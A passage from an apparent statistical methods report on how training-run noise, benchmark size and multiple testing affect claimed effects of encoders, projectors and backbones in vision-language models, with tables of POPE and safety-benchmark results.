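InternVL2.5-8B's SD of 3.09 on MM-Vet is compatible with a true SD from 1.9 to 8.9 points. On POPE, the lowest SD estimate is 0.15 (interval 0.09 to 0.43) and the highest is 0.47 (interval 0.28 to 1.35). These intervals overlap, so the table is weak evidence that any of the five models is more stable than another.

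Researchers can get a better estimate by pooling across models, if they assume that all the models have the same true SD. Each of SR's five models contributes four degrees of freedom, so the pooled estimate of 0.29 has 20, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.42. This counts the three POPE sets only once, because they share photographs and questions. A factorial study can pool its own cells in the same way. Twelve cells with two runs each give twelve degrees of freedom, although each cell alone provides almost no information about s.

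All of these intervals assume that scores are roughly normal, but sometimes a run fails to learn the task and scores far below the others. If one run in ten fails this way, a set of five runs will often include no failures, and s will then be much too small.

### Similar scores, different answers

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured how often runs with similar scores give different answers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a text model, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, mean accuracy was 85.05% with an SD of 0.24 points. But two runs gave the same answer to only 94.78% of the questions on average. Both were right on 82.44%, so each alone was right on about another 2.6%, or roughly 85 of the 3,270 validation questions. Because these two groups of questions are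 about the same size, the runs' total scores are nearly equal.

For two runs that disagree on a share q of n items, with each disagreement equally likely to favour either run, the earlier formula for paired comparisons gives a variance of q/n. That is twice the variance of one run's score, so

s = √(q/(2n))

For BoolQ this predicts an s of 0.28 points, close to what Zhou and colleagues observed. For POPE, we can use the formula in reverse to estimate how often two runs disagree. If we treat F1 as accuracy and assume disagreements are independent, an s of 0.29 points on 3,000 questions implies disagreement on about 5% of them. Two runs of LLaVA-1.5 with identical POPE scores may therefore give different answers to around 150 questions.

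Papers often show photographs on which the old model invented an object and the model with the new encoder did not. Retraining the old model would also correct some of its mistakes, so a few chosen photographs can't show whether the new encoder corrected more than retraining would have.

The formula can also show whether a new run changes answers independently or shifts the whole test, for example by making the model more likely to answer "yes". SEED-Bench has almost five times as many questions as a POPE set, but its SDs are about the same. Independent disagreements could explain LLaVA-1.5's SD of 0.32 points on SEED-Bench only if two runs disagreed on 29% of the questions. That seems high for two runs of the same recipe, so part of the variation probably comes from shifts that affect the whole test.

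Some tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study were far less stable than BoolQ. On their SuperGLUE version of RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the SD was 18.2 points around a mean of 69.6%. An SD this large suggests that some runs failed outright. Tasks with smaller training sets tended to have larger SDs, but the relationship was weak.

### Separating retraining from retesting

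*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) separates the effect of retraining from the noise from sampling answers. It adapts Qwen3-VL-8B to find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial photographs and images of defects in wood, using a handful of labelled examples. Training leaves the model frozen and adjusts only a "soft prompt" of one to three vectors between the image and the question. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards correct labels and accurate boxes.

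The researchers trained the soft prompt with three seeds on each of eight datasets. They also took one trained prompt per dataset and repeated only the test with three seeds. For each dataset, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores. Across retrained prompts, it ranged from 0.8 to 7.6 points and averaged 3.6. Across repeated tests, it averaged 0.17 and never exceeded 0.51, so nearly all the variation in this set-up came from training.

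For comparison, they retrained a LoRA version of the same model, with 175 million trainable parameters instead of the soft prompt's few thousand. Its SDs averaged 1.1 points. The paper reports that the soft prompt's SD is 7.9 times as large on average, but one dataset with a ratio of 36.9 accounts for much of that average. The median ratio is about 3.6, and on two datasets the LoRA scores varied more.

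The paper attributes the soft prompt's instability to different random starting points. But every prompt in this comparison starts from the vector for a space character, so the seed more likely affected the scores by changing the order of the training examples. On the dataset with the largest SD, one trained prompt scores 28.8 in the retraining table but 12 to 13 when the researchers test it again, supposedly with the same settings. Using the lower score would reduce the SD from 7.6 points to about 4.

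These results come from object detection with very little training data, so the values should not be applied to the POPE score of a model trained on 665,000 examples. They do show that getting consistent scores when retesting the same trained model is not evidence that retraining it would also give consistent scores.

### Safety scores

The best evidence on safety comes from text-only models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets from which earlier researchers had removed all safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They also trained Llama on its own answers, which brought the total to 150 checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered 440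 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, and its harmfulness score is the share of requests it complied with, as judged by an automatic judge.

Fine-tuning on the two original datasets raised this score substantially for both models with every seed. Smaller effects were less reliable. Llama's average score was higher at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges across the five seeds overlapped so much that comparing one run at each temperature could have shown the opposite.

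Among twenty combinations of model, dataset and checkpoint, the score varied most for Llama after four passes through one dataset, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Fraser and colleagues report ranges, not SDs, but five draws from a normal distribution span 2.3 SDs on average, so a range of 9 points corresponds to an s of roughly 3.9. This probably overstates the usual variation, because it is based on the widest range and because the example appears to come from the tests at temperature 0.7, where randomness in the sampled answers adds to the effect of retraining.

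If a run's result on each request were independent of its results on the others, the SD at a score of 0.78 would be at most √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or 2.0 points. A 9-point range would then be very unusual for one set of five runs, but not very surprising in one of twenty such sets. If the true SD was higher than 2.0 points, some runs must have been more likely than others to comply with requests in general.

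A vision-language model may well behave similarly. LLaVA's second stage also updates a chat model's weights on ordinary instructions, and the backbone could lose more of its safety behavior in one run than in another. But a literature search found no run-to-run SDs for a multimodal safety test, and SR's 14 benchmarks include neither a safety test nor a caption test such as CHAIR. The 2026 studies with vision-language models retrain small added parts or fine-tune for narrow tasks, so they do not supply the missing SDs.

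Until someone measures s for safety scores, a study has to estimate it from its own runs. The formula for disagreements gives a rough starting value. If two runs disagreed on 15% of SIUO's 167 pairs, and those disagreements were independent, s would be 2.1 points. Any general shift towards refusal or compliance would increase s further.

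## How large are the component effects that studies report?

In published comparisons, changing the projector moves POPE by less than 1 point, and changing the backbone usually moves it by 0 to 3. Changing the encoder moves it by anywhere from a few tenths of a point to about 20, depending mainly on how poor the weaker encoder is. Safety scores can differ more between backbones than POPE does, but none of the comparisons below measures how an encoder or a projector affects them. All of the comparisons report one training run per configuration, so each difference includes the run-to-run noise of two models. On a POPE set, that noise has an SD of about 0.4 points (√2 times the single-model SD of 0.29).

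### Seventy encoders and three backbones

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained 210 models, one for each combination of 70 vision encoders and three small backbones. They used these models to test low-compute methods of predicting which encoder would work best. Every model used LLaVA-1.5's training data, a two-layer projector and a frozen encoder. The 11 benchmarks include POPE but no safety test. All models answered the same questions, up to 1,000 per benchmark, with greedy decoding. The paper gives the seed for drawing these questions but mentions no training seed or repeated runs.

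Yang and colleagues conclude from the average over the 11 benchmarks that no encoder is best for every backbone. The margins are small for single runs. With the SmolLM2 backbone, the best encoder leads the next one by 0.07 points. With Qwen2.5, the best encoder leads the one that was best with Qwen3 by only 0.7 points.

The effects on POPE are easier to see in a smaller grid. The table includes every encoder listed as a ViT-L (a vision transformer with roughly 300 million parameters), at its lowest resolution. The selection depends only on the encoders' names, not their scores. The first five encoders were trained on image-text pairs, and the other three on images alone. Scores are F1 in percent.

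| Encoder | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.2 | 85.2 | 66.6 | 80.3 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 79.7 | 85.8 | 64.3 | 76.6 |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs | 81.0 | 85.5 | 70.5 | 79.0 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 88.7 | 82.9 | 66.1 | 79.2 |
| SigLIP2 | 89.3 | 83.1 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| DINOv2 | 89.9 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| DINOv3 | 71.6 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
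| Pixio | 90.1 | 85.4 | 69.4 | 81.6 |
| Mean | 84.9 | 83.2 | 69.0 | 79.0 |

If encoders and backbones acted independently, their mean scores would predict the score of each combination. CLIP is 1.3 points above the overall mean and Qwen2.5 is 5.9 above it, so together they should score 79.0 + 1.3 + 5.9 = 86.2. They score 89.2, which is 3.0 points above the prediction. DINOv2 with Qwen3 scores 10.4 points below its prediction.

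The backbones account for 69% of the variation among the 24 scores, the encoders for 6%, and residual variation for the other 25%. The squared residuals sum to 432, with (8 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 14 residual degrees of freedom, so the residual SD is √(432/14) = 5.6 points. If all eight encoders were equally good, this residual variation would give their means an SD of about 5.6/√3 = 3.2 points, but the observed SD is 2.3. The highest and lowest encoder means differ by 6.8 points, but the grid provides no evidence that any encoder is better than another on POPE.

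Differences between vision encoders depend heavily on the language backbone. SigLIP2 is 0.1 points ahead of CLIP with Qwen2.5, 2.1 behind with Qwen3 and 1.1 ahead with SmolLM2. DINOv2 is 0.7 points ahead of CLIP with Qwen2.5, 10.8 behind with Qwen3 and 11.4 ahead with SmolLM2. Averaged over the three backbones, each encoder differs from CLIP by less than half a point.

Most of the backbone effect comes from SmolLM2, whose mean is 14 to 16 points below the others. With seven of the eight encoders, SmolLM2 scores between 64% and 71%, close to the 67% that a model would score by always answering "yes". A score of exactly 66.28% occurs eight times among the 210 models, which suggests that those models gave the same answer to every question. So the gap may mainly reflect SmolLM2's tendency to answer "yes". The two Qwen backbones differ by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 3.0.

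Ordinary noise is too small to explain a residual SD of 5.6 points. If two models disagree on 12% of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions adds about 0.8 points of noise to each score, and retraining SR's models with different seeds added less than half a point. Some encoders may suit one backbone better than another, and some training runs may have partly failed. At 512 pixels, SigLIP2's ViT-L ranks fourth of all 210 models with Qwen2.5 (average 54.5 over the 11 benchmarks) and 122nd with Qwen3 (39.2). With Qwen3, raising the resolution from 384 to 512 pixels reduced its DocVQA score from 21.5 to 7.9. Sharper images should make documents easier to read, so a bad run seems more likely than a real incompatibility, but this can't be checked with only one run per cell.

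Effects are larger when the encoders differ more. Averaged over the two Qwen backbones, the largest SigLIP2 encoder at 384 pixels scores 88.2% on POPE. DINO ViT-S/16, a small 2021 encoder trained without text, scores 67.4%, which is about what a model would score by always answering "yes". The 21-point gap is therefore between a very strong encoder and one that the model apparently could hardly use.

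Named encoders differ in size, resolution and training at once, so even a clear encoder effect doesn't show which property caused it. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these properties by training every part from scratch with equal total computation. An encoder trained together with the backbone did as well as a separately pretrained one, while models without an encoder were worse at answering questions about images. The study reports visual question answering and language scores but not hallucination or safety scores, so it can't provide an effect size for either.

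### Different backbones with the same encoder

*LLaVA-MORE* (Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues, 2025) combined five language-model backbones with the same CLIP encoder and kept the projector design, data and training settings of LLaVA-1.5. On POPE's 8,910 questions, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 both scored 85.1%, Phi-4-3.8B scored 85.9%, Gemma-2-2B 86.0% and Gemma-2-9B 86.8%. The largest gap is 1.7 points, and the median gap across all pairs of backbones is about 0.9.

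The DeepSeek version of Llama-3.1 and the original have equal POPE scores, but on the English part of MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, the DeepSeek version scored 61.3% and the original 72.4%. Cocchi and colleagues describe their models as less prone to object hallucination, but both Llama versions score below the 85.6% they list for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE.

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision (2025)* makes a narrower change: it varies only how the backbone learned to follow instructions. The researchers took three base models and fine-tuned each in two ways on text. In standard tuning, the model learns to produce a response to a question. In the new method, relevant background text comes just before the response, and the model learns to produce only the response, not the background text. The hope is that the model learns to rely on what it is given, whether text or an image. All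 six backbones then went through the same LLaVA training. The table gives the scores with standard tuning and then with the new method:

| Base model | POPE, F1 | AMBER captions, CHAIR (lower is better) | AMBER yes/no, F1 | LLaVA-Wild, graded by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84.7 → 85.5 | 9.3 → 7.3 | 65.0 → 71.4 | 53.4 → 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3 → 87.7 | 9.1 → 8.6 | 66.5 → 71.7 | 55.7 → 74.2 |
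| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.9 → 88.8 | 8.5 → 7.2 | 70.8 → 72.3 | 60.1 → 78.5 |

The three POPE gains are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 points. None would be convincing alone, but together they average 0.7, with a standard error of 0.15 based on their spread. The mean is 4.6 standard errors from zero, just above the 4.3 needed for significance with only three differences. The base model has a larger effect, with Qwen 2.5 scoring about 3 points higher than Llama 2 when averaged over the two kinds of tuning.

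The LLaVA-Wild result depends heavily on the scoring instructions. For the same models, the average gain is 18.1 points when the instructions tell GPT-4 to penalise hallucinations, but 8.8 points with the original instructions.

One of the AMBER results is less favourable than the paper suggests. AMBER also measures the share of captions with any hallucination, which is normally an error rate, but the paper marks higher values as better. With the new method, this share falls from 38.8% to 30.5% for Llama 2, but rises from 39.8% to 47.2% for Llama 3.1 and from 34.4% to 40.2% for Qwen 2.5. In those two cases, the captions also mention more of the objects that are in the image. Longer captions could explain both changes. If so, whether the new backbone hallucinates more or less would depend on the chosen measure.

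### One component at a time in VL-Mamba

Few studies compare projectors directly. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2024) do so in *VL-Mamba*, and they also report an early example of a very small encoder effect. Their backbone was Mamba, a type of language model that doesn't use the usual attention mechanism. They changed one component at a time and otherwise kept the two-stage LLaVA recipe. Some of their projectors add a "scan" module, which passes over the image patches in several directions.

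| Change | POPE | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder: CLIP to SigLIP | 84.9 → 85.2 | 30.6 → 30.9 |
| Backbone: 1.4 to 2.8 billion parameters | 84.5 → 84.7 | 24.0 → 28.5 |
| Backbone: about twice as much training text | 84.7 → 84.9 | 28.5 → 30.6 |
| Projector: two-layer network to scan plus two-layer network | 85.2 → 85.3 | 30.9 → 30.6 |
| Projector: two-layer network to two-direction scan plus two linear layers | 85.2 → 84.4 | 30.9 → 32.6 |
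| Projector: two-layer network to four-direction scan plus two linear layers | 85.2 → 85.0 | 30.9 → 31.1 |

On MM-Vet, which has just over 200 questions, the encoder's gain of 0.3 points amounts to less than one question. Two published POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B also differ by 0.3 points, with 85.9% in Qiao and colleagues' table and 85.6% in Cocchi and colleagues'. The encoders may still differ in ways that POPE doesn't detect, since SigLIP raised the score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, from 44.6% to 47.5%.

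The four projectors differ by at most 0.9 points on POPE. For their final model, Qiao and colleagues chose the projector with the lowest POPE score because it did better on most other tests. All these results come from models with fewer than 3 billion backbone parameters, so they may not apply to larger ones.

### Backbones and safety

Vision-language training can change safety more than the choice of backbone does. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-Chat, a chat model with safety training, with the LLaVA recipe after removing unsafe examples from the data (*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*). The attack success rate on text-only requests, judged by the safety classifier LLaMA-Guard 3, rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and from 11.6% to 58.7% with Vicuna as the backbone.

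The training also removed most of a large difference between these backbones. As text models, LLaMA-2-Chat refused 68% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, and Vicuna refused 27%. After vision-language training, they refused 20% and 25%, respectively. A backbone's behaviour as a text model therefore poorly predicts its effect in the finished vision-language model.

The study also tested several ways of adding safety training, as well as Tulu-2, which has the same architecture as LLaMA-2-Chat but different tuning. The table shows average attack success rates in percent, with a dash for combinations without a result. The image tests are MM-SafetyBench, SIUO and FigStep.

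| Safety training | Tests | LLaMA-2-Chat | Tulu-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 54.4 | 64.7 | 58.7 |
| None | Image | 96.2 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Safety examples mixed into the second stage | Text | 44.8 | – | 51.1 |
| Safety examples mixed into the second stage | Image | 3.1 | – | 8.0 |
| Safety examples in a separate final stage | Text | 0.7 | – | 1.0 |
| Safety examples in a separate final stage | Image | 0.7 | – | 1.1 |
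| Preference training with images | Text | – | 19.5 | 33.9 |
| Preference training with images | Image | – | 14.0 | 21.3 |

Without safety training, the backbones differ by at most 1.9 points on the image tests, but nearly every attack succeeds, which leaves little room for a difference. The gap grows to 4.9 points when the second training stage includes safety examples and to 7.3 after preference training, in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers. It almost disappears when a separate final stage brings both attack success rates close to zero. A study of safety effects therefore needs a training recipe and a test that keep these rates away from 0% and 100%.

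The figures for preference training are approximate because Tulu-2's averages do not match its scores on the individual tests. Averaging those scores with the weights used in the other rows would change the gap from 14 to about 11 points on text and from 7 to about 8 on images.

Other rows are also doubtful. Vicuna's averages without safety training are identical to those the paper lists for the public LLaVA-1.5 model, so they may come from that model, whose training data did not go through the same filter. The paper also gives a second set of results, 58.6% on text and 97.3% on images, for what it describes as the same LLaMA-2 model without safety training. These are 4.2 and 1.1 points above the values in the table, and the discrepancies are about as large as the gaps between LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna. Either the researchers trained this model twice or some results are in the wrong row. Either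 way, the differences between backbones without safety training are too uncertain to use as effect sizes.

### Effect sizes by component and benchmark

The next table gives roughly the smallest, middle and largest differences from these comparisons, in points:

| Component | Type of test | Small | Typical | Large | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Yes/no hallucination | 0.2 | 2 | 7 (21 with a very weak encoder) | Yang and colleagues |
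| Encoder | Caption hallucination | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | – |
| Encoder | Safety | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | – |
| Projector | Yes/no hallucination | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Qiao and colleagues |
| Projector | Caption hallucination | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | – |
| Projector | Safety | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | – |
| Backbone | Yes/no hallucination, POPE | 0 | 1 | 3 (about 15 with SmolLM2) | Cocchi and colleagues |
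| Backbone | Caption hallucination, CHAIR | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* |
| Backbone | Free answers graded by GPT-4 | 3 | 9 | 18 | *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* |
| Backbone | Safety, text requests | 0.4 | 6 | 11–14 | Lee, Kim and colleagues |
| Backbone | Safety, image requests | 0.4 | 1–2 | 7–8 | Lee, Kim and colleagues |

These values are probably too large on average. Noise adds to the differences between single runs, which explains why a grid with no clear encoder effect can still give a typical encoder effect of 2 points. Researchers who propose a new component are also more likely to publish if it improves the scores, and they may try several versions before choosing one. This selection is less of a problem in a grid like that of Yang and colleagues, which includes the failures. For a new encoder of similar size and quality, or a new projector,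 a POPE effect of 1 point or less is more realistic than the values in the "large" column.

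## How does noise turn into a false component effect?

Most of the noise in a component study is unrelated to the components. A lucky seed is as likely to favor encoder A as encoder B, so it raises the estimated difference in some studies and lowers it in others. Over many studies, the estimates average out to the true difference. Unequal judge error is an exception because it pushes the estimate in the same direction every time. Random noise leads to false findings when researchers leave part of it out of the standard error, count it as variation that a component explains, or report mainly the comparisons in which it produced a large difference.

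### Many items but only one run

Suppose encoders A and B are equally good. Researchers train one model with each, test both on the same items and calculate an SE of 0.5 points from the item differences. They will declare an effect if the scores differ by more than 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 points. But each model's score also varies between training runs, with an SD of, say, 0.4 points. The true variance of the difference is 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.57, so its SD is 0.75 points. The 0.98-point threshold is only 1.3 of these SDs from zero, so a difference that large occurs by chance 19% of the time instead of 5%.

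Adding items makes this worse. The item-based SE shrinks, and the threshold with it, while the training-run deviations stay the same:

| Number of items | Item-based SE | True SD of the difference | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.75 | 19% |
| 4 times as many | 0.25 | 0.62 | 43% |
| 100 times as many | 0.05 | 0.57 | 86% |

In this example, 0.4 is the SD of the training-run deviation alone. A measured run-to-run SD (s) also includes noise on individual items, some of which is already included in the item-based SE. If 0.4 were a measured s, the false-positive rate in the first row would be between 8% and 19%. For POPE, the earlier values (s = 0.29, paired SE = 0.52) give a rate between 5% and 12%. In both ranges, the lower figure applies if retraining changes answers to individual questions independently, and the higher one applies if it shifts scores across the whole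 test.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured the false-positive rate by comparing a method with itself. They trained the same small text-labelling network 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the seed, then randomly split the models in half and treated the halves as two different methods. They compared pairs of models, one from each half, with a bootstrap over the test items. At the 5% level, between 10.7% and 34.5% of the pairs differed significantly, depending on the task. When the task was finding names in English news, a difference of about 0.4 points was enough for significance, but one pair in twenty differed by more than 0.8.

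Choosing the best of 50 runs on separate development data before the comparison helped only a little, and 9.4% to 29.1% of the pairs still differed significantly. These networks are far smaller than a vision-language model, so the percentages don't carry over to LLaVA, but component studies often compare single runs in the same way.

The bootstrap works correctly here, but it only supports a comparison of the two trained models, which is narrower than a claim about the methods used to train them. For claims about a method, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends training with several seeds, resampling the test data for each trained system and pooling all the scores into one interval. That interval shows how a single new run might score. It is wider than necessary for the average of several runs, and only a rough guide with two or three seeds.

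Single runs can mislead even if nobody calculates an SE. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of language models that train on their own answers, repeated one method based on majority voting with three seeds and tested every version on the same 175 problems. With the first seed, the model gained 20 problems and lost 11. With the other two, it lost more than it gained (19 gained and 29 lost, then 18 gained and 24 lost). None of these changes would have been significant in an item-based test, but a table reporting only the first seed would have shown an improvement.

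### Choosing the error term

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the underlying mistake with an invented cat-food test. For 28 days, a tester serves one recipe in the morning and another in the evening and weighs how much is eaten. A standard test on the 56 meals gives a p-value of 0.09 (the probability of a difference at least this large if cats liked both recipes equally). But the meals were eaten by only seven cats, and repeated meals by the same cat are not independent evidence about cats in general.

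In a component study, a model's answers are repeated measurements of a single training run, however many questions it answers. The questions are also a sample. Barr and colleagues credit this point to Clark, who argued in 1973 that the words in a language experiment vary in their own ways, as participants do, and that a finding should hold for other words too. According to Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, ignoring one of the two samples can raise the false-positive rate to at least ten times the intended level in extreme cases.

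The noise against which to compare an effect depends on whether a single training run produces both of the scores being compared. Each run has only one encoder, so a lucky run raises that encoder's results on every question. But researchers test each run on both random and adversarial POPE questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the run's overall luck.

| Effect | Variation to test it against |
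|---|---|
| Main effect or interaction of encoder, projector and backbone | Scores of repeated runs of the same cell, and the effect's variation across items |
| Gap between random and adversarial questions | That gap's variation across runs of the same cell, and the variation between items of each type |
| Difference between two encoders in that gap | The gap's variation across runs of the same cell, and the encoder effect's variation across items of each type |

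Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give standard errors for psychology experiments with samples of both participants and test materials. One of their designs fits a component study. In it, each participant belongs to only one condition, while the same materials appear in all conditions. If we replace participants with training runs, and train m runs with each of two encoders and test them all on n items, their formula becomes

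SE² = 2σ_run²/m + τ²/n + 2σ_e²/(mn)

Here σ_run is the SD of the training-run deviation, τ² is the variance of the encoder's effect across items, and σ_e² is the remaining variance in a single answer's score, which includes run-by-item deviations, answer sampling and random judge error. With one run per encoder, an SE computed across items includes the second and third terms but omits the first.

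For claims limited to the benchmark's own items, the simplest correct method is to average each run's answers and treat the run as one observation. Suppose a study trains two runs in each of the four cells of the invented two-by-two table. The differences between runs in the same cell give an estimate of s with 4 degrees of freedom. Each encoder has four runs, so the encoder's main effect has an SE of s × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.71s, or 0.21 points if s is 0.29. With only 4 degrees of freedom, the estimated effect must be at least 2.78 SEs, or 0.57 points, from zero to be significant at the 5% level. Using the usual 1.96 would lower the threshold to 0.40 points and produce too many false positives.

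### What a mixed model adds

Averaging over items leaves out τ², the variation in the encoder's effect from item to item. A mixed model estimates all three terms together. It contains fixed effects, which are the component effects of interest, and random effects, which describe the spread of the runs and items that the study happened to use. In R, a common statistics language, researchers could write it as

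`score ~ encoder * projector * backbone + (1 | run) + (1 + encoder + projector + backbone | item)`

The first part includes all main effects and interactions. The term `(1 | run)` gives each run its own deviation. The last term gives each item its own difficulty and lets every component effect vary by item. Runs don't get their own component effects because each run has only one encoder. This matches the structure Judd and colleagues prescribe for their design.

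Shortening the last term to `(1 | item)` makes the model fit faster. The shorter model still accounts for item difficulty, but it assumes that an encoder has the same effect on all items. Barr and colleagues found in simulations that this simplification can produce "catastrophically high" false-positive rates if the effect varies between items. A study that also claims an interaction should let that interaction vary across items, and one that uses POPE needs a similar term for photographs.

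Each run needs a unique label, such as "encoder A, backbone X, run 1". If every cell has a "run 1" and a "run 2", the software will treat all models labelled "run 1" as the same run. Runs in different cells that use the same seed can have something in common, since they see the examples in the same order, but they are still separate runs.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired comparison to many models, using a mixed-effects model with language models as fixed effects and questions as random effects. It has no term for training runs, so its tests apply only to the particular trained models compared. Questioning one model in many separate sessions has the same limit. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats each session as the experimental unit, which suits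 studies of how a given model responds. For an encoder effect, the unit is the training run, so even a hundred sessions with one model count as a single unit.

With yes/no scores, analysts usually fit a logistic mixed model, which measures effects as changes in the odds of a correct answer. This can change the conclusion about whether components interact. Suppose encoder B multiplies the odds by 1.5 relative to encoder A with either backbone. If A scores 50% with the weaker backbone, B will score 60%. If A scores 90% with the stronger one, B will score 93.1%. The gain is 10 points with the weaker backbone and 3.1 with the stronger, which is a large interaction in points but none in odds. Researchers should therefore decide which scale to use before they look at the results.

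### One run per cell

A factorial study with one run per cell has exactly as many scores as quantities to estimate, so it has no data left to estimate how much a repeated run would differ. In the invented two-by-two table, all four accuracies are needed to estimate the overall mean, two main effects and one interaction.

The same happens in larger designs. Three encoders, three projectors and two backbones make 18 cells, and 18 scores have 17 degrees of freedom around their mean. The main effects use 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 of them, the interactions between two components use 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the interaction among all three uses the last 4. The data look the same whether a score is unexpectedly low because those three components work badly together or because the run went badly.

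One option is to drop the three-way interaction from the model and treat its variation as noise. *DEPART* (2026) does this because it has only one score for each combination of language model, benchmark and language, so a three-way term could not be separated from noise. If there is no real three-way interaction, those 4 degrees of freedom give a valid but imprecise estimate of the noise. If there is one, the estimate is too large, and real main effects may not reach significance.

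Item-level answers don't solve the problem. A full model fitted to 18 × 3,000 answers without a term for runs will give the three-way interaction a small SE, so a single bad run can appear as a highly significant incompatibility between components. The bad run also shifts the main effects. If one run partly fails and scores 3 points too low, its encoder's average over six runs falls by 0.5 points, and its backbone's average over nine falls by 0.33. On POPE, projectors typically differ by about half a point.

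### Variance that the components seem to explain

Studies sometimes report what share of the variation in scores each component explains, usually measured by eta-squared. To calculate it for the encoder, researchers square the difference between the mean score of each run's encoder and the overall mean, then add up these squares over all runs. They divide this sum by the sum of the squared differences between each run's own score and the overall mean.

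Eta-squared can't be negative, so noise always increases it from zero. If no component has any effect, noise spreads evenly over the degrees of freedom, and the expected share of each factor is its own degrees of freedom divided by the total. In the study with 18 single runs, pure noise would on average give these shares:

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 5 | 29% |
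| Two-way interactions | 8 | 47% |
| Three-way interaction | 4 | 24% |

A finding that "components and their pairwise interactions explain 76% of the variance" would therefore be ordinary for 18 equally good models. The shares also vary a lot between studies. If the noise is normally distributed, main effects alone will appear to explain more than 56% of the variance in one study in twenty, even if there are no real main effects.

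Omega-squared corrects for this by subtracting the amount that noise would be expected to contribute:

omega-squared = (SS_factor − df_factor × MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

SS stands for the sums of squares described above, df_factor is the factor's degrees of freedom, and MS_error is the residual sum of squares divided by its own degrees of freedom. For the earlier grid of eight encoders and three backbones on POPE, the residual sum of squares is 432 with 14 degrees of freedom, so MS_error is 30.9. The total sum of squares is about 1,759, and the encoders account for about 108 of it, with 7 degrees of freedom. Their eta-squared is 6%, but their omega-squared is (108 − 7 × 30.9)/(1,759 + 30.9), or −6%. The backbones' share falls only from 69% by eta-squared to 65% by omega-squared.

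An estimated share can be negative even though the true share cannot. This happens when the encoder means are closer together than the residual variation alone would make them on average. An estimate that is right on average must sometimes be too low, so when the true share is zero, the estimate must sometimes be negative. Researchers who replace negative values with zero before averaging over several benchmarks reintroduce part of the bias, because they raise the negative estimates but leave the overestimates unchanged.

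Mixed models have a related problem, because they can estimate the run variance as exactly zero when it isn't. The software usually doesn't allow a negative variance, so it reports zero when the estimate would otherwise be negative. Suppose a study trains two runs in each of four cells, and the training-run deviation contributes as much variance to a run's score as the remaining item noise does. The estimated run variance will be zero in about 26% of such studies, and the SE will then be based on items alone, as if retraining had no effect. A zero estimate from four pairs of runs doesn't justify dropping the run term and relying on the thousands of items.

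Shares of variance and other standardised effect sizes also depend on how many answers go into each score. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people responded to 420 words. Responses were about 16 milliseconds faster in one condition, an effect of 0.087 standard deviations of a single response. When they averaged each person's responses first, the standardised effect rose to 0.87 with all 420 words, but only to 0.19 with 20 words. Similarly, an encoder effect of the same number of points explains a larger share of the variance on a long benchmark than on a short one, because longer benchmarks average out more noise.

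### Many tests

Even with a correct SE, 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false positive. A factorial study easily reaches 20 tests. Three components have three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction, which makes seven tests per benchmark and 21 across three benchmarks.

The tests in a real study are not independent, because the study evaluates the same training runs on every benchmark. This reduces the chance of at least one false positive but makes false positives tend to occur together. A run that happens to be good at spotting objects will score well on all three POPE sets and perhaps on AMBER, so an encoder's significant lead on four hallucination tests may come from one lucky run.

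The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.25% instead of 5%, which requires an estimate about 3 SEs from zero. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

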